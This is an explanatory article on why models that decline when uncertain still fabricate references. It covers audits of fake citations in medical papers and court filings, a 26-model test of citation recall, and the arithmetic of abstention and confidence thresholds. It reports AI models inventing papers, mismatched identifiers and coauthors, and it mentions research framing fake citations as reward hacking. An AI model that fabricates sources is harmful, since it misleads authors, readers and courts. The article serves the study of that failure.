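# Why declining to answer when uncertain reduces but does not end fabrication by language models

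## What abstention and fabricated identifiers are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people ask it questions in a chat window. Some of its answers are false, though they usually read as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. One of the most studied kinds is the invented reference, a citation to a scientific paper that nobody wrote, complete with title, authors, journal and serial number.

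An obvious remedy for fabrication is for the model to say that it does not know. Some models now do this fairly often, which helps, but they still invent papers, court cases and software names in the answers they do give. The everyday terms "refusing" and "making things up" cover several behaviours that need separate names.

### Declining, refusing and hedging

Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks reliable knowledge. For example, a model abstains when it is asked for the paper behind a claim about heart failure and replies that it cannot give a trustworthy reference. A safety refusal can look much the same, but the model refuses because the answer might do harm. If it refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent, the instructions it withholds may well be correct. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often does not necessarily make it less likely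 to invent a reference.

The research literature often uses "abstention" for both. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on the subject, define it as refusing to answer a query, whatever the reason, and sort the reasons with a small formal scheme. For a query *x* and a draft answer *y*, a system designer defines three scores between 0 and 1:

- *a(x)*, how answerable the query is;
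- *c(x, y)*, how confident the model is in the draft;
- *h(x)* or *h(x, y)*, how well the query, or the query together with the draft, accords with human values.

A function *r(x, y)* then determines whether the model refuses. It equals 1, a full refusal, if any score is 0, and it equals 0, meaning the draft goes out, if all the scores are 1. In every other case, the designer supplies a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a cut-off. Abstention in the narrow sense corresponds to a low *c*, a safety refusal to a low *h*, and an ambiguous or unanswerable question to a low *a*. Wen and colleagues offer this as an idealised workflow, not a description of how commercial chatbots work.

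Hedging means answering with a warning, for instance that the details may be wrong and the reader should check them. Wen and colleagues treat expressions of uncertainty as part of a spectrum of abstention. That is reasonable for an open question where the doubt is itself informative, but it doesn't suit references, because a reader can paste a hedged reference into a manuscript without the warning. A hedged answer should therefore count as an answer when measuring errors.

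Partial abstention lies between answering and declining. Wen and colleagues use the term for contradictory replies, in which the model says it cannot answer and then guesses. With references, a model can abstain partially in more useful ways, such as giving a title and journal but leaving the serial number blank, or listing four papers when the user wanted ten. This is hard to recognise from the output alone. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models identical requests for references. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano listed 3,555 and 3,293 references in total, while each of the other eight listed between 6,802 and 8,952. Those two models also had the smallest shares of references that Naser could not match to a real work. They may have left out the papers they were least sure of, or they may just write shorter lists, and the totals don't show which.

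### What makes an identifier different from a fact

An identifier is a string that picks out one thing in a registry. The kinds that matter most for fabrication are these:

- A DOI (digital object identifier) points to a publication. It starts with "10.", then has a number for the organisation that registered it, a slash, and a suffix of that organisation's choosing.
- A PubMed number is the serial number of an entry in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.
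- A case citation gives the volume, series and page where a court decision begins. The citation 347 U.S. 483 means volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, page 483, which is *Brown v. Board of Education*.
- A package name tells an installer which bundle of code to fetch from a public software registry.
- A URL is the address of a web page.

These identifiers are largely arbitrary. Someone who forgets the year of a discovery can often work it out from other things they know, but they can't work out a drug trial's PubMed number from what they know about the trial. A nearly correct identifier is also useless. If a treaty's date is off by one year, the reader still has roughly the right idea, but a citation to 347 U.S. 497 instead of 347 U.S. 483 leads to a different case, *Bolling v. Sharpe*. A wrong package name makes the installation fail or downloads whatever someone else has registered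 under that name.

Anyone can check an identifier. Looking up a paper's DOI takes a few seconds, while scholars may argue for years over whether the paper's conclusion is sound. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares American legal citations with more than 18 million in the project's CourtListener archive and flags those it cannot find. Hicks says the service does not test whether a case supports the point for which a lawyer cites it, so somebody still has to read the case.

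### Three ways for a reference to be wrong

An illustration helps here, and every detail of it is invented. Suppose that a journal had really published this paper:

> Okafor N, Lindqvist E, Rao P. Night shifts and blood pressure in hospital porters. *Journal of Occupational Cardiology*, 2019. DOI 10.5555/joc.2019.0417

A user asks a model for a reference on shift work and blood pressure. The model might go wrong in any of these ways:

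| What the model writes | What a search finds | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor N, Lindqvist E. Rotating shifts and arterial stiffness in hospital porters. 2020. DOI 10.5555/joc.2020.0388 | No such paper and no such DOI | Fabricated item |
| The true title, authors and year, with DOI 10.5555/joc.2019.0471 | The paper exists, but this DOI belongs to an article on pacemaker batteries | Mismatched identifier |
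| The true title, year and DOI, with the authors "Okafor N, Hansen T, Mehta S" | The paper exists and the DOI leads to it, but Hansen and Mehta had no part in it | Wrong authors |

A fabricated identifier is an identifier, or a reference carrying one, that matches no real item. A mismatched identifier exists but belongs to a different item. The harm from citation errors varies considerably. If a reference lists the wrong authors, the DOI still leads the reader to the right paper, but someone loses credit for their work. If the identifier is mismatched, the reader reaches the wrong paper but can find the right one by searching for its title. If the cited item is fabricated, the reader can't find it because it doesn't exist.

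All of these faults occur in practice. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They found the exact title of a real study of adipose tissue paired with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper, and many references with a correct first author and invented coauthors. One reference can also combine faults, as when a title that matches no paper carries a DOI that opens a real but unrelated one. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a reference is real, because the DOI must lead to the paper with the cited title.

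Calling a reference fabricated is slightly less certain when the check uses its title than when it uses a number such as a DOI, which either resolves or does not. A title search depends on indexes that have gaps and on rules for how close a match must be. When Naser had a model with web search re-examine 75 references that the matching software had classed as hallucinated, 8 turned out to be real. Fabrication rates based on title searches are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, though not by enough to change the general picture.

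### How a well-formed identifier comes out without being recalled

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps:

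P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this loop checks a registry unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool. The model relies on patterns in its training text, which contains a vast number of DOIs with the same overall format. After the letters "DOI", the opening "10." is therefore close to certain. A plausible publisher's number and a slash follow easily, and for a well-known journal, its abbreviation and the year may too. But the last digits belong to a single paper, and the training text may have contained them only a few times or never. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loop still picks one, so the resulting DOI has the right form but its last digits are guesswork.

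Small chances of error also compound across an identifier. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of eight digits right, and the chances are independent, it gets the whole string right only about 43% of the time. A model produces a correctly recalled identifier by the same process, with the probability concentrated on the right digit at each step. The result looks no different from a guess.

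On this account, fabrication should be more common where the literature is thin. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues that is consistent with this. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, and 28 to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

### Counting errors when a model sometimes declines

A model that declines some requests has two error rates, and a headline can give a very different impression depending on which one it quotes. Coverage is the share of requests that the model answers. The all-response rate is the number of errors divided by all requests, including those declined. The answered-only rate is the number of errors divided by the requests answered. A model that declines 50 out of 100 requests and gets 10 wrong has 50% coverage, an all-response rate of 10% and an answered-only rate of 20%.

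### How much fabrication reaches the record

The first well-known measurement of fabricated references dates from 2023. According to Naser, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Both models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as a starting point.

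In a research letter that *The Lancet* published in May 2026, Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University examined how many such references get past authors, reviewers and editors. The group audited 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles. Among the 97.1 million references it verified, the group found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers at the time of the audit.

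The method made the same distinction between fabricated and mismatched references. For each reference, the software fetched the record behind the printed identifier and compared it with the printed details. If they disagreed, and the reference passed several filters meant to exclude false alarms, the software searched four indexes for the work. It classified a reference found in none of them as fabricated, and a real work with the wrong identifier as a reference error. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, gives the system's precision as 91%, so about one flag in eleven was mistaken.

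Only about one in 24,000 of the references checked was fabricated, but the share of papers affected is rising. According to CIDRAP, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two. A 2025 paper on urinary-diversion surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30, each fitted to its narrow topic and credited to real urologists. The audit cannot show that a language model wrote any particular fabricated reference. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with language models would have started to reach print, but Topaz's group also names paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive indexes as possible contributors.

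Judges who catch invented cases often write about them, so court decisions provide a record of fabrication. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2026, Hicks reports, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Most concerned people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. The count comes from a public database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It counts court decisions rather than individual citations, and includes some decisions about AI-generated arguments as well as fake cases. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

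A running total can only go up, so it is a poor guide to whether new cases are becoming more or less common. New cases involving AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360. Better models could explain the fall, but so could lawyers checking more carefully or judges no longer thinking the matter worth a written decision.

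## A test of 26 models asked for a missing reference

Topaz's group couldn't learn from the *Lancet* audit which models invent references or how often a model declines to supply one, because a printed reference carries no trace of the program that wrote it. Topaz and colleagues therefore tested 26 models directly and posted the study as a preprint in September 2026. They had in mind a common situation, in which an author states a fact and asks the software for a citation. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz says that fake citations get into papers this way. He describes how an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted one, which passed through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

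### How the test worked

The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The missing reference was real in 19 passages. In the other 50, it was one the group had earlier identified as fabricated, and the researchers wanted to see whether the same text would prompt another fabrication.

The researchers gave each model the full passage and asked for the complete missing reference, including title, authors, journal, year, and a PubMed number or DOI. The models came from eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI) and dated from March 2023 to May 2026. None had web search. The researchers used two wordings of the request, repeated each one, and where possible tried two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. After discarding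 359 empty or fragmentary replies, they had 24,518 responses.

Software did the first sorting, with no language model involved. It searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly work) and Google Scholar, and scored how closely the model's title resembled the titles it found. The score comes from a standard Python routine:

similarity = 2M / T

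Here M is the number of characters in the stretches that the two titles share, and T is the total number of characters in both. Identical titles score 1. The researchers treated 0.90 or more as a possible match and then looked at each one themselves, since two different papers can have very similar titles. Every response went into one of four groups:

- *Verifiable*: the title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier in the response leads to that paper.
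- *Partial match*: the title matches a real paper, but no identifier in the response leads to it.
- *Fabricated*: the title matches no paper in the four indexes.
- *Declined*: the model refused to supply a reference.

A mismatched identifier therefore usually makes a reference a partial match. Wrong authors don't affect the grouping, so the researchers added a stricter test for verifiable references. They counted a reference as correct in every field only if its journal, year and authors also matched the real record. The listed authors had to match the real ones in order, by surname and first initial, though a model could stop early and write "et al." without penalty.

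A model could pass by naming any real paper, even an irrelevant one. The researchers did not score whether the paper supported the passage or whether it was the one they had removed, and 50 of the passages had no real paper to recover. The success rates below are therefore probably higher than they would be if a careful author had checked the references.

### How often the models fabricated and how often they declined

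Across all the responses, the models fabricated 55.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.2 to 60.5). Another 30.9% of responses were verifiable and 12.0% were partial matches. The models declined in the remaining 1.7%. These averages hide enormous differences, as a selection of the results from Topaz and colleagues makes clear:

| Model | Released | Verifiable (%) | Partial match (%) | Fabricated (%) | Declined (%) |
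|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 34.3 | 18.2 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 51.1 | 15.2 | 33.6 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 40.2 | 0.2 |
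| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 34.6 | 14.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 10.8 | 17.7 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 3B | Dec 2025 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, but it declined more than half the time. It declined about 199 of 382 requests and fabricated 39 references, which is 10.2% of all its responses. Among the roughly 183 responses in which it gave an answer, the fabrication rate was 21.3%, higher than one would expect if it had mainly declined requests it was going to get wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all its responses and declined only 2.6% of requests. The difference between 10.2% and 13.0% could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.8 is 6.3% to 14.4%.

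Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 14.9% of its responses. Both it and Opus 4.8 explained that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information, so these were abstentions, not safety refusals. Every other model declined in under 3% of responses, and eleven never declined. These two models account for about 346 of the 409 declined requests, based on the response counts in the study's appendix. The overall rate of 1.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical model declines.

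The percentages also count responses, and each model was given the same passages several times. The published totals don't show whether Opus 4.8's 52.1% rate means that it always declined on about half the passages or that it declined only some of the time on nearly all of them. In the second case, a user who asked again would often get a reference.

The five models first released in 2026 had a fabrication rate of 35.3%. This is lower than the overall rate, but it depends heavily on which models are in the group. Mistral Small produced about half of the group's fabricated references, and the rate for the other four was roughly 24%. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may also do better partly because their training text extends to a later date.

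Model size also seems to matter. Whenever a developer had models of different sizes in the test, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. The verifiable share was 0.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 12.9% for the one with 235 billion. Models that anyone can download did not clearly do better or worse than proprietary ones. DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model, fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models, while OpenAI's two downloadable models had fabrication rates of 78.6% and 89.2%.

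The models rarely repeated the fabrications that had appeared in print. For those 50 passages, the titles they gave had a mean similarity of only 0.34 to the original fake titles, and 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. The models seem to have mostly made up new references rather than picked up fake ones from the published literature.

### Errors in references to real papers

Only 48.3% of the verifiable references were correct in every field. The models gave the right journal in 97.1% of them and the right year in 95.8%. Of the 7,478 that named at least one individual author, only 51.7% had the right authors, mostly because the models invented coauthors. Verifiable references made up 30.9% of responses, so 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field (0.309 × 0.483). Among the 2026 models, the share was 31.8%.

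The label "correct in every field" slightly overstates accuracy because only one identifier had to work. A reference with the right PubMed number and a wrong DOI could still qualify.

Models that were equally good at finding a real paper could differ greatly in how accurately they described it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same share of verifiable references, but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%. As a result, Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of all its responses, the highest share in the study, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%. Sonnet 4.5's low fabrication rate therefore makes its references seem more accurate than they were.

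Partial matches were wrong in different ways. One model gave the correct title of an immunotherapy paper with the identifier of an economics paper. The journal was right in only 67.7% of partial matches and the year in 65.0%, far below the figures for verifiable references. Some partial matches may be due to chance rather than recall, since a model that invents a generic title will occasionally produce a real one.

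Declining to give a reference does little to prevent such errors, because it is a single decision about the whole reference. A model that has the right title, journal and first author has identified a real paper that the reader can look up, and the reader would lose that if the model declined because it was unsure of the fourth author. It would serve the reader better to leave out only the uncertain part, for instance by writing "et al." after the first author. Topaz and colleagues gave full credit for "et al.", but models often filled in the names anyway.

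Models that often declined still gave wrong author lists when they did answer. The two that declined most, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, got the authors wrong in 26.5% and 38.2% of their verifiable references. Opus 4.6, which hardly ever declined, got them wrong in 21.3%. The samples are too small to rank the two Opus models on author accuracy.

### How the test conditions affect the rates

The request for every bibliographic field probably increased fabrication, because it left little room for a vague but honest answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 50.6% of the time in the 26-model test, but none of the 40 citations it produced in a small clinical comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, was fabricated. However, 34 of those 40 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify a document, so they are not much use to someone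 who wants to check a claim. The questions also differed between the two studies, so the wording of the request may not explain the whole difference.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, isolated the effect of the prompt more cleanly. The experiment put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), and changed only the instructions. On the medical questions, the share of responses with at least one fabricated citation came out as follows:

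- 43.5% when the model saw only the question;
- 54.5% when the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations in a standard format;
- 14.5% when the prompt instead told the model to say so plainly if it wasn't certain that a source existed.

Much of that last drop came from models citing less often. Across all three subjects, 67.7% of responses to the bare question contained a citation, but only 31.9% did when the prompt invited the model to admit uncertainty. Naboulsi tested no closed models such as Claude or GPT-5.5, and some of the twelve had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to the models Topaz and colleagues tested, but many of those models would probably have declined more often if the prompt had encouraged it.

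The test measured what the 26 models could recall without web search, which also limits what the results mean for everyday use. A product with a good search tool may do much better. In the hypospadias comparison, all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that searches the medical literature for clinicians, were verifiable.

The choice of passages may matter too. Fifty of the 69 had already appeared in print with a fabricated reference, possibly because it was hard to find a real source for the claim. If so, they were harder than the average request. Topaz and colleagues adjusted each model's results to the same mix of 50 and 19 passages, which made little difference. That adjustment corrects for gaps in coverage but can't make the mix more typical.

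Title searches can miss real works, so a few of the references counted as fabricated may be real. For this reason, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice from chatbots, separates "non-retrievable" references from "fabricated" ones. The problem is probably modest here, because the search also used OpenAlex, where it found 548 real works outside the biomedical literature. When the researchers accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers, the verifiable share fell to 18.0%, but the fabricated share stayed at 55.4%. That unchanged share is reassuring only about identifiers, since the researchers classified references as fabricated by title alone.

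Asking about papers that don't exist avoids the index problem. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper by the developers of a research assistant, describes such a test. Any DOI in the answer is fabricated, and declining is always the right response. But this kind of test can't measure how often a model declines when it could have given a real reference, so a model that declined every request would score well.

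Comparisons between individual models need some caution because the number of responses per model ranged from 382 to 1,378, three models received only 48 to 53 of the passages, and some ran at the temperature their developer had set. Topaz and colleagues therefore call the comparisons descriptive. The overall rate is more reliable, since giving every model equal weight lowered it only from 55.4% to 54.7%. These differences in testing could not explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Ministral 3B, but they could explain a gap of two or three points.

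### Later evidence

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. One obstacle is that Topaz and colleagues are withholding the passages and the full model outputs because these could identify the papers that contain fabricated references. They plan to deposit the prompts, the list of model versions and the scoring script, so other researchers could repeat the procedure with their own passages.

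A broader analysis reported by *Nature* comes closest to challenging the 26-model test's results. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers collected 50 widely cited traits of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models never or almost never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources, whereas the best models in the 26-model test still fabricated at least a tenth of the time.

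Both results could be right. The analysis included later models, and prompts that older models failed on may be easier than a request for the source of a narrow biomedical claim. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review, so it is weak grounds for dismissing the higher rates, although the 26-model study is itself a preprint. In response, Topaz pointed to the rise in fabricated references in print, which he thinks probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones.

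Anthropic has also released newer models since the 26-model test. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), a study of how false claims spread between AI agents, included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Running the same 69 passages on models of that generation would be the most direct way to test whether fabrication has become as rare as the *Nature* report suggests.

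## How abstention changes the error rate, and what it leaves

Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated the smallest share of references in the 26-model test, and it also declined more than half of the requests. How much declining lowered its fabrication rate depends on which requests it declined. If a model declines every request it would have gotten wrong, all its remaining answers are good. Declining at random reduces the number of answers without changing their average quality.

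### The arithmetic of declining

Let *c* stand for coverage and *r(c)* for the answered-only error rate at that coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, split the rate as follows:

r(c) = r₀/c − g − ((1 − c)/c) × q

- *r₀* is the error rate when the model answers everything.
- *g* is the gain from better answering. It equals the number of wrong answers that the abstention method turns into right ones, minus the number of right answers it spoils, divided by the number of answers given.
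- *q* is rejection precision, the share of declined requests that the model would have got wrong.

The formula only counts errors and answers, so it holds exactly for any model. It divides all the original errors by the smaller number of answers, which gives r₀/c, then subtracts the errors that the method corrected or withheld. A filter that only decides whether to show a finished answer can't improve the answer, so its *g* is zero. Training a model to abstain, however, may also change how well it answers.

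Suppose a model receives 100 requests for a reference, would fabricate 40 references if it answered every request, and declines 50 of the requests. If *g* is zero, the formula reduces to r(c) = 0.8 − q.

| Rejection precision | Fabrications avoided | Fabrications left in 50 answers | Answered-only rate | Real references lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (random) | 20 | 20 | 40% | 30 |
| 60% | 30 | 10 | 20% | 20 |
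| 80% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

Declining 50 requests at random halves the number of fabrications, but the rate among answers stays at 40%. That rate falls only when rejection precision is higher than r₀. It reaches zero only if the model declines all 40 requests that would have led to fabrications, which is impossible if it declines fewer than 40 in total. If it declined 20 requests instead of 50, at least 20 fabrications would remain in 80 answers, a rate of at least 25%.

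One experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how many errors can remain even when most of the withheld answers are wrong. They put questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Their results imply that the model would have got about 67% of the questions wrong if it had answered them all. They then withheld about half of the answers using semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings disagree. Of the withheld answers, 88% were wrong, but so were 46% of those that got through. Even if every withheld answer had been wrong, about 35% of the rest would have been wrong too, because the filter withheld fewer answers than the model had got wrong.

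A filter that needs less computation, based on the average probability of the tokens in the answer, had a rejection precision of 68% on the same questions, only one percentage point above the 67% that random withholding would have achieved.

### How well Claude Opus 4.8 selected

The same arithmetic sets limits on what declining did for Opus 4.8. Topaz and colleagues didn't test what it would have written for the 52.1% of requests that it declined. If having to answer everything would have left its existing answers unchanged, including the fabrications that made up 10.2% of all responses, its fabrication rate would have been:

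forced rate = 10.2% + 52.1% × q

If the model chose which requests to decline no better than at random, *q* was the same as its answered-only rate, 21.3%, and the forced rate would also have been 21.3%. If it would have fabricated an answer to every request it declined, the forced rate would have been 62.3%. The forced rate could be below 21.3% only if the model was more likely to decline the requests it could handle. Between the two main cases, declining removed about half to five-sixths of the fabrications the model would otherwise have produced. The published data don't show where in that range the true figure falls. The answered-only rate could be about a third of the forced rate, even though 21.3% looks poor for a model that declines so often.

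Claude Opus 4.6, the previous Opus model, declined almost nothing and fabricated 18.5% of the time. If Opus 4.8 would have matched that rate when forced to answer, only about 16% of the requests it declined would have led to a fabrication, slightly less than if it had declined requests at random. But Opus 4.8 may recall references less well than Opus 4.6, and the rates are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

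Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined, yet it fabricated in only 13.3% of the requests it answered. If it had declined at random until it answered as few requests as Opus 4.8, it would have fabricated in about 6.4% of all responses, compared with 10.2% for Opus 4.8. On this test, Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have given users fewer fabrications for the same number of answers.

The two models differ in their training and in what they can recall, as well as in how often they decline, and they answered different sets of requests. Their results therefore don't show that declining made Opus 4.8 less reliable, or that Sonnet 4.5 would gain nothing by declining more. To measure the effect of declining, researchers would have to test Opus 4.8 with and without the option to decline.

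### Asking again without the option to decline

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind. The model may first answer or decline each question. The researchers then instruct it to answer the questions it declined. Rejection precision is the share of these forced answers that are wrong.

Pan and colleagues also use the results to calculate a score called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting the question wrong. A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline a question it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two probabilities are unrelated. Because the test records only one decision per question, the researchers must infer these probabilities. They assume that hidden scores for declining and for error follow a joint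 normal distribution, and find the correlation that best fits the observed counts. In the example above, the model with 60% rejection precision would score about 0.59.

Pan and colleagues report Refusal Index scores between 0.36 and 0.54 for five open-weight models on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The models' choices of which questions to decline were clearly better than random but far from perfect. When prompts told the models to be more cautious, their answers became more accurate, but on average the Refusal Index hardly changed. The models declined more often without getting better at identifying which questions to decline. A user who adds "say so if you are not sure" to a request for references should therefore expect fewer fabrications, but also fewer real references.

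One model may decline questions that another can answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested models trained with different penalties for mistakes, and gave the problems they declined to a model trained with no penalty. On MATH, a set of competition problems, that model solved a third of the problems declined by a model whose penalty for an error equalled its reward for a correct answer. When the penalty was ten times the reward, the penalized model declined about a third of all the problems, and the model without a penalty solved 75.2% of those declined problems.

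Such a low rejection precision can be reasonable. If an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, avoiding one error is worth giving up three correct answers. Whether the same trade suits a request for references depends on whether the author checks them. A fabricated reference wastes a few minutes of the author's time if they check every reference, but it may be published if they check none.

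The format of a question can also make a forced answer look better informed than it is. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took true-or-false questions to which models had answered "unknown" and removed that option. The models then got between 52.5% and 83.4% right, depending on the model and the dataset. Random guessing would get half right, so the share that a model really knew is 2P − 1, where P is the share it got right. This share ranged from 5% to 67%, with a pooled estimate of about 32%. References need much less correction, because a guess seldom matches the title of a real paper.

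Another way to test whether models decline the right questions is to remove the right answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, replacing the correct option with a wrong one so that a model ought to decline. All eight models declined more often after the change, but the increase was statistically clear for only two. The increases were also small compared with the differences between models, whose rates of declining ranged from 0% to 63% when the right answer was available. A high rate of declining is therefore weak evidence that a model declines the right questions.

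### What a confidence threshold allows through

Many systems decline according to a threshold. The system estimates the probability *p* that an answer is right and gives the answer only if *p* is greater than some value *t*. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes this the best policy. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining earns nothing. The expected score for answering is

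p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

which is positive whenever *p* exceeds *t*.

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Each answer above the threshold t still has up to a 1 − t chance of being wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, up to one answer in ten may be wrong over the long run. The actual rate is usually lower, since many answers will be well above the threshold. If half of them had a confidence of 0.92 and half 0.98, 5% would be wrong. But some errors will remain unless the model declines everything that isn't certain. These errors don't show that the model misjudged its confidence, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right is sometimes wrong.

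Real systems aren't perfectly calibrated, and calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to estimate whether answers from Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model, were right. They calibrated the component on 500 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, then used it without adjustment on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

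| Threshold | Most errors allowed if calibrated | Errors among TriviaQA answers | Errors among NQ-Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

The error rates stayed within the limit on TriviaQA but went well over it on NQ-Open. Part of the excess came from the grading, which accepted only exact matches to a listed answer. A human reviewer checked a sample of responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 19 NQ-Open responses the software had marked wrong were correct. Even with those corrections, the system scored slightly worse on NQ-Open than one that declined every question, though the difference could be due to chance. A threshold tested on trivia may not suit requests about obscure medical papers. Terven and colleagues note that statistical methods can guarantee a limit on wrong answers, but only under assumptions that a change of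 dataset may break.

High thresholds can also leave very few answers. At a threshold of 0.85, a simpler filter based on Qwen3-14B's own confidence let through only two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers. Both were right, but a reference tool that answered so rarely would be of little use.

Telling a model which threshold to use may have little effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open-weight models a scoring rule with a stated threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, and the threshold barely changed how often they declined. But the models had some usable information about their own reliability. When the researchers asked the models whether their answers were true, recalibrated the probabilities and applied a threshold of 0.5 themselves, the system answered 46% of the questions on average and got 71% of those right.

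### Errors held with high confidence

A higher threshold removes only the errors whose confidence falls below it. Suppose the model is as confident in 8 of the 40 fabrications from the earlier example as it is in its best real references. No threshold can remove those 8 without also removing the real references. If the model answers 50 requests, including those 8, at least 16% of its answers are fabricated.

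Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors of this kind in short factual questions. They used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness.
2. They asked each question again after a distracting introduction. One was in the voice of a child working on a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.
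3. They collected the new wrong answers and measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.
4. They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample.

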